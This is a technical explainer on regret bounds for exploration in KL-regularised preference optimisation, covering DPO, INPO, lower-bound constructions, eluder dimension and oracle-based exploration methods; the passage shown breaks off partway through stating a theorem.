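# Regret guarantees for exploration in KL-regularised preference optimisation, and the cost of oracle-based methods

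## The training loop, the KL-regularised objective and what regret measures

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and an update makes answers like the winner more likely. It is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that adapts a language model to what people want. Most versions include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

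Developers often repeat this process over many rounds. They then have to decide which answers the judge should compare, a decision that doesn't arise with a fixed dataset. Votes cost money, and the learner gains very little from one more vote on a kind of answer that the judge has already compared a thousand times. Choosing comparisons for what they will teach the learner is called exploration. Theorists have proved bounds on regret, which is how much a learner loses while it is still finding out what the judge prefers. Their results differ on whether deliberate exploration is necessary, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in definitions.

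### One round of training

A policy, written π(y|x), is a language model seen as a rule that gives each response y a probability, given a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. In the simplest online method, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, take as their baseline, round t runs like this:

1. A prompt x arrives from a fixed distribution of prompts.
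2. The learner samples two responses from the current policy π_t.
3. A judge, either a person or another AI model, votes for one of them. The vote is noisy, so the better response sometimes loses.
4. The learner adds the labelled pair to all the earlier ones and fits the next policy, π_{t+1}, to the whole collection.

Retraining a large model after every vote would be far too expensive, so in practice each round contains a large batch of prompts. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) notes that the teams behind Claude and LLaMA 2 ran roughly one round a week, collecting new votes from crowdworkers on each updated model.

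Most proposals for better exploration change step 2. The second response can come from the reference policy instead of the current one, or from a separate policy the learner picks because its responses would be informative.

### Two models of the vote

To prove anything, one has to say how votes arise. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model: every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and the probability that y₁ beats y₂ depends only on the difference in reward,

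P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a coin flip, and a lead of 1 gives a win probability of about 73%.

A general preference model replaces the reward with a table of win probabilities, constrained only by P(y₁ ≻ y₂) + P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 1. Such a table can contain cycles, even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three equal groups of judges rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. A reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Preferences can rule out a reward even without a full cycle. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an instance in which a always beats b, b always beats c, and a and c tie. The tie requires a and c to have equal rewards, so b's reward cannot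 be both lower than a's and higher than c's.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that human choices can be intransitive, and reports that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict votes with only about 70% accuracy. The accuracy figure is weak evidence on its own, because noisy votes would lower accuracy even if a reward existed. The paper also compares a Bradley-Terry model with a general preference model trained from the same checkpoint on the same data. With LLaMA3-8B, the general model scored 94.8% on reasoning comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model scored 87.8%, while the two were nearly level on chat and safety. This is a practical reason to prefer the general model, but it doesn't show that the preferences contained cycles.

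### The objective and its solution

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the learner wants a policy with high reward that stays near the reference:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts and over responses from π. The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses; it is zero when the two policies agree. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β lets the model move far. (Notation varies between papers: Ye and colleagues write η for 1/β, while Xiong and colleagues write η for β itself.)

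*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising movement away from the reference model. A learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

The best policy has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In words, take the reference probabilities and multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. To see why this is optimal, solve the formula for r and put the result back into J. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

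J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So β log Z is the best achievable value, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π‖π*).

A two-response example shows how much β matters. Suppose the reference policy gives response A, which has reward 0, with probability 0.99 and response B, which has reward 1, with probability 0.01.

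| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor exp(1/β) applied to B | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| Probability of B under π* | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| Best value, J(π*) | 0.017 | 0.540 |
| Value of staying at the reference | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Shortfall from staying there | 0.007 | 0.530 |

B beats A in 73% of votes whether β is 1 or 0.1. With β = 1, the optimal policy barely differs from the reference, and a learner that never discovers B loses almost nothing. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers B nearly every time, and a learner that never discovers B loses more than half a unit of value in every round.

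Computing π* for a real model is another matter, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 responses of length 100. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum. Solving the closed form for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of each vote in terms of the policy alone, and the learner can fit the policy to the votes by maximum likelihood. Write y⁺ for the response that won the vote and y⁻ for the one that lost. The resulting loss, which gives direct preference optimisation (DPO) its name, is

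L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ) ].

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the step is larger where the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Training uses no separate reward model, and the loss has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty enters through the reference probabilities inside the loss.

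However, the DPO loss covers only the pairs in the dataset. Informally, according to Xiong and colleagues, DPO can reach π* only with an infinite dataset that covers the whole space of prompts and responses. In the example, a dataset with no comparisons involving B gives no information about B, and a policy that always chooses A fits it well. DPO therefore still requires choosing which responses to compare.

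### The game for general preferences

Without a reward, "the best policy" needs another meaning. The standard answer is a game between two policies, in which each tries to win the vote while staying near the reference:

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β KL(π₂‖π_ref).

Here P(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the chance that a response from π₁ beats one from π₂. The first player maximises J and the second minimises it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Ye and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium among policies that give positive probability to the same responses as π_ref, and that both players use the same policy in it. The value of the game is ½. When the penalty is negligible, the equilibrium policy's responses beat those of any other policy at least half the time.

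In the A-B-C cycle with a uniform reference policy, symmetry gives the answer: respond with each of the three equally often. Anything more predictable is open to exploitation. In general the equilibrium satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β),

which looks like the earlier closed form with the win rate against π* in place of the reward. But π* now stands on both sides. The learner has an equation to solve, where before it had a formula to evaluate.

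The two objectives also differ when a reward does exist, which makes values of β hard to compare across papers. In the earlier example, B is the good response, A is the dull one, and β = 0.1. The game uses B's advantage in win rate, which is 0.23 against any opponent, while the reward-based objective uses its advantage in reward, which is 1. The equilibrium policy therefore produces B only about 9% of the time, while the reward-based optimum produces it 99.6% of the time. Ye and colleagues observe that if the payoff were the log-odds of winning, the game would split into two separate reward problems of the earlier kind. They use the raw win probability mostly for historical reasons.

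The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from equilibrium:

gap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂).

The gap measures how well the strongest opponent does against π in each player's role, and it is zero only at the equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, the gap is twice the strongest opponent's advantage over the even value of ½. In the cycle, a policy that almost always answers A loses about two thirds of the votes to an opponent that answers C, so the strongest opponent's advantage is at least about 1/6 and the gap is at least about 1/3.

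### Regret and what its growth rate means

Regret adds up the shortfalls of the policies that the learner used along the way. With a reward,

Regret(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

For general preferences, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each term with the strongest opponent's advantage against π_t, which is half the duality gap.

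Developers mostly want one good model at the end and may not care about total regret, but the total limits how bad the best policy can be. If the total regret after T rounds is R, at least one of the T policies has a shortfall of R/T or less, because the smallest of a set of numbers can't exceed their average. That policy may not be the last one, so it still has to be found. Xie and colleagues return the best policy of the run and suggest using validation data to identify it.

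Suppose a theorem bounds regret by C√T for some constant C. The average is then at most C/√T, and pushing it below a target error ε takes about C²/ε² rounds. If the bound is C log T, the average is C log T / T, and the number of rounds is about C/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. For C = 1 (and natural logarithms) the difference looks like this:

| Target error ε | Rounds if regret is √T | Rounds if regret is log T |
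|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 650 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 9,100 |

Improving accuracy tenfold requires a hundred times as many rounds under the first bound, but only about eighteen times as many (from 0.1 to 0.01) or fourteen times as many (from 0.01 to 0.001) under the second. These figures assume C = 1, which does not hold in real theorems, and some of the constants grow exponentially in 1/β. A logarithmic bound with a very large constant can be useless at any practical number of rounds.

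In the general-preference setting, papers also use "regret" for different sums. Nan and colleagues define it against one fixed competitor, the policy that would have done best over all T rounds together, and they prove that this quantity is never larger than half the summed duality gaps. It can be much smaller. For example, a learner in the A-B-C cycle, with a uniform reference and β = 0.01, might answer A in one round, B in the next, C in the next, and so on. An opponent chosen afresh each round would have an advantage of about 0.17 every time. No fixed opponent can beat all three answers, and the regret against the best one is only about 0.011 per round. Each of the learner's policies is poor, but an equal mixture of them is the equilibrium. Low regret against a fixed competitor therefore guarantees that the mixture is good, but not that any single policy in it is.

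### What regret leaves out

The sum has one term per round, and that term concerns one policy. Three real costs fall outside it.

The usual definitions of regret count only the policy that produced the first response in each pair and leave out the policy that produced the second. Xiong and colleagues call the first policy the "main agent" and the second the "enhancer", and acknowledge that this arrangement leaves a lot of freedom because the enhancer's poor performance does not count. The learner can send the judge strange or bad second responses without increasing its regret. That seems reasonable with paid annotators, but rather generous to the learner when ordinary users see both answers.

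Regret also doesn't count the votes an algorithm collects. Some algorithms collect one vote per round. ENPO, the exploration method that Nan and colleagues propose, needs on the order of t³ votes in round t in the version they analyse. That is about a million votes in round 100 alone, and some 26 million over the first hundred rounds. They did not try to optimise the batch size, so these numbers may well come down. Still, two algorithms with the same regret curve can differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands in the number of votes they need.

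The last is computation, where the literature uses "oracle" in two unrelated senses. A preference oracle takes a prompt and two responses and returns a noisy vote for one of them. It is an idealised judge, a role that people or AI models fill in practice. A computational oracle is a subroutine that a theorem assumes is available, however much computation it would need, and regret bounds do not count that computation. Ye and colleagues define one of each in the same paper. Their Nash equilibrium oracle takes a preference model and returns the exact equilibrium policy of the game. Xiong and colleagues make a milder assumption, a "policy improvement oracle" that takes a reward function and returns the closed-form optimum, even though that optimum includes an intractable sum. Nan and colleagues also distinguish minimax oracles, which solve a game, from optimisation oracles, which only have to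 minimise or maximise a single objective over the available policies.

### Two measures of how much there is to explore

Regret bounds also contain a factor for the difficulty of the exploration problem, and it usually takes one of two forms.

The eluder dimension concerns generalisation, specifically how often new data can still surprise a learner who fits all the past data. Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced it in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, picturing an adversary, the eluder, who keeps presenting poorly understood options for as long as possible. An option counts as new if two candidate models can make nearly the same predictions for everything seen so far but different predictions for that option. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every option is new in this sense.

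Suppose exactly one of n responses is good. Trying a bad one reveals nothing about which of the others is good, so the eluder can continue for n steps, and the dimension is n. A learner who guesses "bad" every time is nearly always right, but finding the good response is hard, and the eluder dimension measures that difficulty. If rewards are instead a weighted sum of d known features, each vote gives information about many other responses, and the dimension is only about d log(1/ε) at accuracy ε, however many responses there are. Preference learning uses refined versions of this count, sometimes called the eluder coefficient. Wu and colleagues take the largest disagreement between two candidate models on a new pair, divide it by their accumulated disagreement on past pairs, and add up the squares of these ratios over the worst possible sequence, with each round contributing at most 1.

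Coverability measures how well a single sampling distribution can cover every policy in a class when it is chosen with full knowledge of the problem, a question Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) studied in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*. Each distribution μ has a largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all policies in the class and all responses. Coverability is the smallest value of this maximum over all choices of μ.

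In the earlier example with β = 0.1, suppose the class contains just two policies, the reference (99% A) and the optimum (99.6% B). A distribution that gives A and B about half each covers both policies with a ratio just under 2. The reference policy gives B a probability of only 0.01, so its ratio is about 100. If B were a one-in-a-million response under the reference, that ratio could approach a million, while coverability would stay below 2. The learner doesn't know the ideal distribution, but Xie and colleagues proved in 2022, for reinforcement learning with rewards, that its existence is enough for an algorithm that explores deliberately to achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Sampling passively from a policy that starts at the reference has no such guarantee, because good responses may hardly ever appear.

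In the methods of Xiong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, the learner uses computational oracles to find where its data are most uncertain and draws comparisons from there. Xie and colleagues (2024) add an exploration term to the training loss. Nan and colleagues extend that approach to general preferences by combining a modified loss with a search for informative opponents. Wu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty makes deliberate exploration unnecessary, and that regret still grows only as log T when the learner samples greedily from the policy that is optimal for its current best estimate.

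## Why sampling from the current model can miss rare good responses

In the baseline loop, both responses in each pair come from the current policy. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because new responses turn up only through the policy's randomness. A response that the policy almost never produces will almost never get a vote, however good it is.

Xie and colleagues made this worry precise by proving a lower bound for online DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, and Nan and colleagues proved another for a method that learns the preference game.

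### Online DPO with two responses

The first bound uses one prompt and two responses. The good response has reward 1 and the other has reward ½, so the good one is preferred in about 62% of comparisons. The reference policy gives the good response a probability of only ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between two policies, π_ref and the optimum π*.

Online DPO starts at π_ref, and the first pair will probably contain the dull response twice, so the judge compares it with itself. In the DPO loss, the winner and the loser then have the same log-ratio, the two terms cancel, and the loss equals log 2 for every policy, including π_ref and π*. The learner may therefore stay at π_ref, and the proof assumes that it does. The next pair comes from the same policy, and the same thing happens again.

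Over T rounds the learner draws 2T responses, and the chance that none of them is the good one is (1 − ε)^(2T). After ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds that chance is still about 37%. If none of them is, every policy the learner has used falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. A policy that always gives the good response has a value of 7/8, which is its reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8. The reference policy's value is only a little over ½, so for small β the true shortfall is close to 3/8. The theorem's 1/8 is a conservative bound that holds for every β below about 0.087.

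| β | Reference probability of the good response | Rounds covered by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.082 | about 6 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1.3 × 10⁵ |
| 0.005 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |

At β = 0.05 the bound gives a wait of only six rounds, which is negligible. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 multiplies the wait by more than 200,000.

The learning problem itself is easy, and the difficulty comes entirely from how the learner picks its comparisons. Roughly 200 votes between the two responses would usually be enough to tell a 62% win rate from an even one. Xie and colleagues also point out that coverability is at most 2 here.

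β appears in this sampling bound because the proof makes the good response rarer as β falls. It can do so because a smaller β makes a rare good response more worth finding, as in the earlier example with A and B. With β = 0.01, the good response here becomes the optimal policy's majority answer even if the reference policy gives it once in 10²¹ attempts. For a fixed reference policy, lowering β doesn't make the good response any harder to find, because the time it takes to draw a rare response depends only on how rare it is.

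Later papers often cite the bound as the reason to explore. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call exponential dependence on 1/β unacceptable when β is small. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) concludes that some kind of exploration is "necessary in online RLHF". That is stronger than what Xie and colleagues proved. They showed that for each small β there is some reference policy with which passive sampling can fail for a very long time, but not that it fails with every reference policy or forever. Because the failure need not last forever, the bound is consistent with the logarithmic regret that Wu and colleagues proved for greedy sampling, where the constant is exponential in 1/β.

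### How this differs from the weakness of offline training

A better-known problem with offline DPO is that it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and as the policy changes, it begins to give responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Some of those responses may be bad, and no comparison will correct them. Sampling from the current policy helps a great deal, because a bad response that the policy comes to favour soon appears in a pair and may lose to a better one.

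A good response that the policy underrates gets no such correction, because it doesn't appear. Xie and colleagues stress that this failure is conceptually distinct from a lack of data from the current policy, which several empirical papers give as the reason offline DPO does worse than reinforcement learning on a learned reward. In the two-response example, the learner has such data in every round and still fails. Offline DPO also fails there if its dataset comes from the same reference policy. So the bound is consistent with the experimental finding, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge, that passive online training can already improve considerably on offline training.

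Drawing both responses from the current policy can fail even when the reference policy covers everything well. Xie and colleagues state this without giving an example, but a simple one follows. Suppose the reference policy gives the good response and the dull response with probability 50% each, with the same rewards as before and β = 0.01. The learner can choose the reference policy, the optimum, or a mirror image of the optimum that favours the dull response. In the first pair that contains both responses, the dull one wins with probability 38%. If it does, the mirror image fits the data best, and the learner switches to it. That policy gives the good response with probability about 10⁻²², so for any practical length of time the judge sees only two copies of the dull response and the learner cannot correct its mistake. This is one reason XPO, the exploratory method that Xie and colleagues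 propose, draws the second response from a different policy.

### The same failure in the preference game

Nan and colleagues showed that even in a game, where the policy keeps changing as it plays against itself, this change does not ensure that it finds rare good responses. Their bound concerns iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* to approach the game's equilibrium using only preference votes.

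INPO imitates a procedure called mirror descent, which improves the policy against its current self in small steps. With step size η, the exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ηβ) π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The last factor raises the probability of responses that win often against the current policy. The first two factors keep the new policy near both the reference policy and the current one. (Zhang and colleagues write τ for β and use η for the inverse of the step size.)

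The exact update requires the win rate of every possible response, as well as an intractable normalising sum, which cancels as in DPO when two responses are compared. Define

h_t(π, y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − ηβ log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (1−ηβ) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′)).

For the exact update, h_t equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates against π_t. The learner doesn't know these win rates, so INPO samples pairs from π_t, collects a vote on each, and minimises the average of

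(h_t(π, y⁺, y⁻) − η/2)².

Zhang and colleagues proved that, with infinitely many pairs, the exact update is the only policy that minimises the loss even when the constant η/2 replaces the win rates. The proof relies on every pair of responses eventually appearing, which a finite batch doesn't guarantee.

Nan and colleagues use the three-response instance mentioned earlier, in which a beats b, b beats c, and a and c tie. The reference policy gives a and c a probability of ε = exp(−1/(4β)) each and answers b the rest of the time. (This ε is the square of the one in the two-response example.) Training then goes as follows:

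1. The first policy is π_ref. INPO draws n pairs from it, which makes 2n responses, and each of them is b with probability 1 − 2ε. The chance that a or c appears anywhere in the batch is at most 4nε.
2. If neither appears, every pair consists of b and b. All three ratios in h_t are then equal to 1, and their logarithms are 0. So h_t = 0 for every policy π.
3. Each pair contributes (0 − η/2)² = η²/4 to the loss, whichever policy the learner considers. The loss is completely flat, and π_ref minimises it as well as any other policy does.
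4. If the learner keeps π_ref, the next round starts from exactly the same position.

The votes in step 2 still label a winner and a loser, but the labels carry no information when the two responses are identical. The exact update would instead multiply the odds of a over b by about exp(η/2) in its first step, because a almost always wins against π_ref and b wins half the time. Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorems apply to this exact update, which uses the win rate of a from the start, whereas INPO has to estimate that win rate from samples that rarely include a.

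Nan and colleagues added up the risk over all rounds and concluded that if 4n(T+1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β)), every policy stays at π_ref with probability at least 1 − δ. This condition depends only on the total number of votes, n(T+1), so larger batches don't help. Their policy class contains the equilibrium and the policies that exact mirror descent would pass through from π_ref, so the failure doesn't come from a class too small to express the right update.

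### How much the stuck learner loses

An opponent that always gives response a beats the reference policy with probability 1 − ε and incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = ¼. Its value in the game is therefore about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for an even match, and no opponent does noticeably better when β is small. Because the learner's policy never changes, this opponent keeps its advantage of about ¼ in every round. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T, whether the learner is compared with one fixed opponent or a new one each round.

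The proof in the paper gives a weaker figure. It bounds the duality gap from below by 2β KL(π_ref‖π*), which Nan and colleagues call a constant. It is constant over time, but it shrinks as β does:

| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of a | 0.0067 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| Total votes covered, with δ = ½ | 18 | 9.0 × 10⁹ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Lower bound on the gap in the proof | 0.24 | 0.087 | 0.051 |
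| Gap if the opponent may be any policy | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The proof's figure is low because the proof uses the equilibrium policy as the opponent, and that policy isn't the best reply to π_ref. At β = 0.01, the equilibrium policy produces response a about 78% of the time and response c about 21%. Response c gives up little against an opponent that mostly produces a, but it always loses to b, which the stuck learner keeps producing.

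The theorem measures the gap only against opponents in the restricted policy class. But with small steps, the mirror-descent path passes through policies that give response *a* nearly every time, so the gap within the class is also close to ½. The conclusion still holds, though the constant in the proof understates it.

The vote counts in this table are far larger than the round counts for online DPO because Nan and colleagues made the good response rarer, using ¼ in the exponent where Xie and colleagues use ⅛. The difference doesn't show that games are harder to explore.

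### What the constructions leave out

Both bounds depend on a reference policy that almost never gives the good response. If it gave that response 1% of the time, the response would appear within about 50 pairs on average on the same prompt, and passive sampling would be enough. But real training doesn't repeat one prompt. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, INPO draws eight responses per prompt in each round, so a response with a 1% chance has only about an 8% chance of appearing. Whether the model improves on that prompt then depends mostly on what it learns from other prompts, and both examples have only one prompt.

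The proofs also assume that every tie is broken in the way least helpful to the learner. In the two-response example, a learner that broke ties at random would reach the optimal policy within a few rounds, without having learned anything. Still, the assumption has some basis in practice, because a flat loss has zero gradient, so a model trained by gradient steps from π_ref would stay at π_ref.

A more serious limitation is that the loss is flat only because the two responses are identical. Two long answers from a language model are almost never the same string. A vote between two different dull answers changes parameters that the model also uses for answers it hasn't sampled, which could make a rare good answer more or less likely. For instance, if judges prefer careful reasoning in ordinary answers, training on their votes might raise the probability of a correct proof that the model has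 never written. The examples exclude this kind of generalisation by design, so they can't show how often it would help passive sampling find rare good answers.

The bounds are most relevant to prompts where good answers are easy to recognise but very hard to produce. Xie and colleagues write about one such case, novel proofs, which a model is unlikely to find by chance even if a judge could check them quickly. When asked to summarise an email, a decent model already gives good answers much of the time, so the judge can pick them over worse ones from the first round.

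## Exploring by maximising uncertainty with computational oracles

The stuck learners in these examples waste their votes comparing a dull response with itself. A learner that tracked what its votes had already settled could avoid this by sending the judge a different pair.

Because votes are scarce, the first approach to exploration computes before each round which comparison would teach the learner most, and requests a vote on it. A large dataset collected in advance is a poor substitute because policies change so much during training. Ye and colleagues cite measurements from Anthropic in which the trained model gave its responses, on average, more than exp(25) (about 70 billion) times the probability that the initial model gave them. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma chat models of different sizes, so a dataset written by one would contain very little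 that the other is likely to write.

This approach predates its use in language models. In a dueling bandit, a learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) describes an algorithm that picks the most uncertain pair among the options that could still be the best, and proves that its regret over T rounds grows as d√T when the options have d features. In *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) achieve the optimal rate for more general models using a computational oracle that solves regression problems. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) keep a set of all the reward functions that fit the past votes, and consult the judge only when these reward functions differ on a response. None of these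 methods includes a KL penalty.

### Measuring what the votes have settled

Xiong and colleagues added the penalty. They assume the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a list of d known features of the response and θ is a list of unknown weights. A vote between y and y′ then depends only on the difference in their features, v = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′). The learner collects the differences from all past pairs in a matrix,

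V = λI + the sum of vvᵀ over past pairs,

where λ is a small positive number that keeps V invertible. The uncertainty of a new pair is

U = √(vᵀV⁻¹v).

U is large when the new pair differs in a way that past pairs rarely did. Suppose there are two features, a response's length and whether it cites a source, and λ = 1. In 99 past pairs the responses differed only in length, by one unit, and in 3 pairs they differed only in the citation. The diagonal entries of V are then 100 and 4. A new pair that differs only by one unit in length has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one that differs only in the citation has an uncertainty of 0.5. Twelve more pairs that differ only in the citation would halve the second figure. Two identical responses have v = 0 and therefore U = 0, so the comparison the stuck learner tends to choose gets the lowest possible score.

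The measure U bounds the error in the fitted reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted reward difference for any pair is off by at most wU, where w is of order √(d log(T/δ))/γ. Here γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the slope of the sigmoid at B, the largest size allowed for θ. Where the sigmoid is nearly flat, a change in reward hardly affects the votes, so the learner needs many of them.

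Large uncertainties also can't keep occurring, because each vote on an unfamiliar kind of pair makes that kind more familiar. With ten features and λ = 1, the lemma Xiong and colleagues use implies that U can exceed ½ in at most 228 rounds, however long training continues.

### The main agent and the enhancer

The learner now has to turn this measure into a rule for choosing responses. In each round, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues runs as follows:

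1. Fit θ to all the votes so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Give the fitted reward to the policy improvement oracle, which returns the exact optimum for that reward, π_t ∝ π_ref exp(r̂/β). This is the main agent.
3. Choose the enhancer, a second policy π′ whose average features differ from the main agent's in the most uncertain way. Write U_t(π′, π_t) for the uncertainty of that difference. The search covers only policies with β KL(π′‖π_t) ≤ w U_t(π′, π_t).
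4. Sample one response from each policy and ask the judge to vote.

At the end, the learner returns whichever main agent does best on validation data.

The constraint in step 3 lets the enhancer move far from the main agent only if the comparison would give the learner enough information to justify the distance.

Xiong and colleagues think a project needs this search only when it lacks a diverse starting dataset. If the learner has one, it can draw the second response from the reference policy instead, and they prove a separate guarantee for that case. They consider starting with such a dataset realistic, since the LLaMA 2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

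### Why regret grows as √T

The proof compares the main agent with the true optimum π*. Write φ(π) for the average features of a policy's responses, θ* for the true weights and θ̂ for the fitted ones. Because the main agent is exactly optimal for the fitted reward,

J(π*) − J(π_t) = (θ* − θ̂)·(φ(π*) − φ(π_t)) − β KL(π*‖π_t).

The first term on the right is an error in a predicted reward difference, so it is at most w U_t(π*, π_t). Two consequences follow:

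- The left side can't be negative, because π* is optimal. Hence β KL(π*‖π_t) ≤ w U_t(π*, π_t), which is exactly the constraint in step 3. The optimum is always among the policies that the enhancer's search covers.
- The enhancer has the largest uncertainty of all the policies in that search, so the main agent's shortfall is at most w times the enhancer's uncertainty.

The learner can't compare its policy with π*, which it doesn't know, so it collects votes on a pair of policies that is at least as uncertain as that comparison would be. This uncertainty can't stay high, because its squares add up to roughly d log T over the whole run. The uncertainties therefore add up to about √(dT), ignoring logarithms, and multiplying by w gives regret of order (d/γ)√T. Xiong and colleagues keep the negative KL terms in their final bound, where these can only lower the regret, but don't use them to improve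 on the √T rate. Later analyses make more use of the KL penalty and obtain regret that grows logarithmically in T.

The first equation relies on the policy improvement oracle. If training only came close to the optimum for the fitted reward, an extra optimisation error would appear on the right-hand side in every round. A constant error would add up to regret proportional to T, however well the learner chose its comparisons. With the oracle, learning from votes becomes a purely statistical problem in the proof. The oracle covers only step 2, however, and the theorem also assumes an exact solution to the separate optimisation over policies in step 3.

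The earlier worry that the enhancer could send the judge terrible responses without penalty is smaller here, because Xiong and colleagues also bound the average shortfall of the two policies at the same √T rate. The constraint in step 3 makes this possible by keeping the enhancer's value within 2wU_t of the main agent's.

With large batches, which are more practical, about d log d rounds are provably enough to find a policy within ε of the optimum, using on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) votes in total. That total depends on the complexity of the reward, not on the size of the language model. This is a good argument for the approach, because judging whether a text is polite takes a far simpler model than writing one, so there may be much less to learn about the reward than about language.

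### The same strategy for general preferences

Ye and colleagues removed the assumption that a reward exists. Their learner has a finite class 𝒫 of candidate preference models. Each model is a complete table of win probabilities, and the class includes the true table P*. They note that standard techniques extend the result to infinite classes. The algorithm has the same structure as before, but each line must be adapted.

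**Fit the preference model.** The learner takes P̂_t, the candidate that gives the past votes the highest likelihood.

The Nash equilibrium oracle computes the main agent's policy, π_t, from the fitted table P̂_t. This policy is the equilibrium of the regularised game, so if P̂_t were correct, no opponent could gain anything against it.

**Choose the enhancer.** Without features, there is no matrix V. Ye and colleagues measure uncertainty by the disagreement between candidate models. Their information ratio for the main agent and a possible enhancer π′ is

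Γ_t(π_t, π′) = max over P in 𝒫 of |P(π_t ≻ π′) − P̂_t(π_t ≻ π′)| / √(λ + D_t(P)).

The numerator measures how much the predictions of P and the fitted model P̂_t differ for the new comparison. D_t(P) is the average squared difference between their predictions in each earlier batch of comparisons, summed over batches. The ratio is large if some candidate P fits the past comparisons almost as well as P̂_t but makes a very different prediction for the new one. The enhancer is the policy with the largest ratio.

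The learner draws m prompts, samples one response from the main agent and one from the enhancer for each prompt, and collects a vote on each pair. It then refits the model and starts again.

In the three-response instance where INPO failed, a always beats b, but the reference policy answers b almost every time. Suppose the fitted model has all three responses tied, so the main agent is the reference policy, and another candidate model has a beating b every time. The two models differ by ½ on a against b but agree on b against b, so no number of votes on b against b can separate them. With λ set as in the theorem below and a target error of 0.1, √λ is 1/30, and the ratio is about 15 for an enhancer that answers a and nearly 0 for one that answers b.

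The learner therefore sends a rare response to the judge in the first batch. After one batch comparing a with b, the ratio for that pair falls to about 1, and after four batches to about ½. By contrast, at β = 0.01, INPO could still be stuck after nine billion votes.

### What the theorem guarantees

The number of rounds depends on the eluder coefficient d(𝒫, λ, T). As before, it limits how much the squared ratios can add up to. (From here on, d means this coefficient and not the number of features.) Theorem 2 of Ye and colleagues sets

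- T to the number of rounds at which T ≥ 2d(𝒫, λ, T), and
- m = 18T log(2T|𝒫|/δ)/ε².

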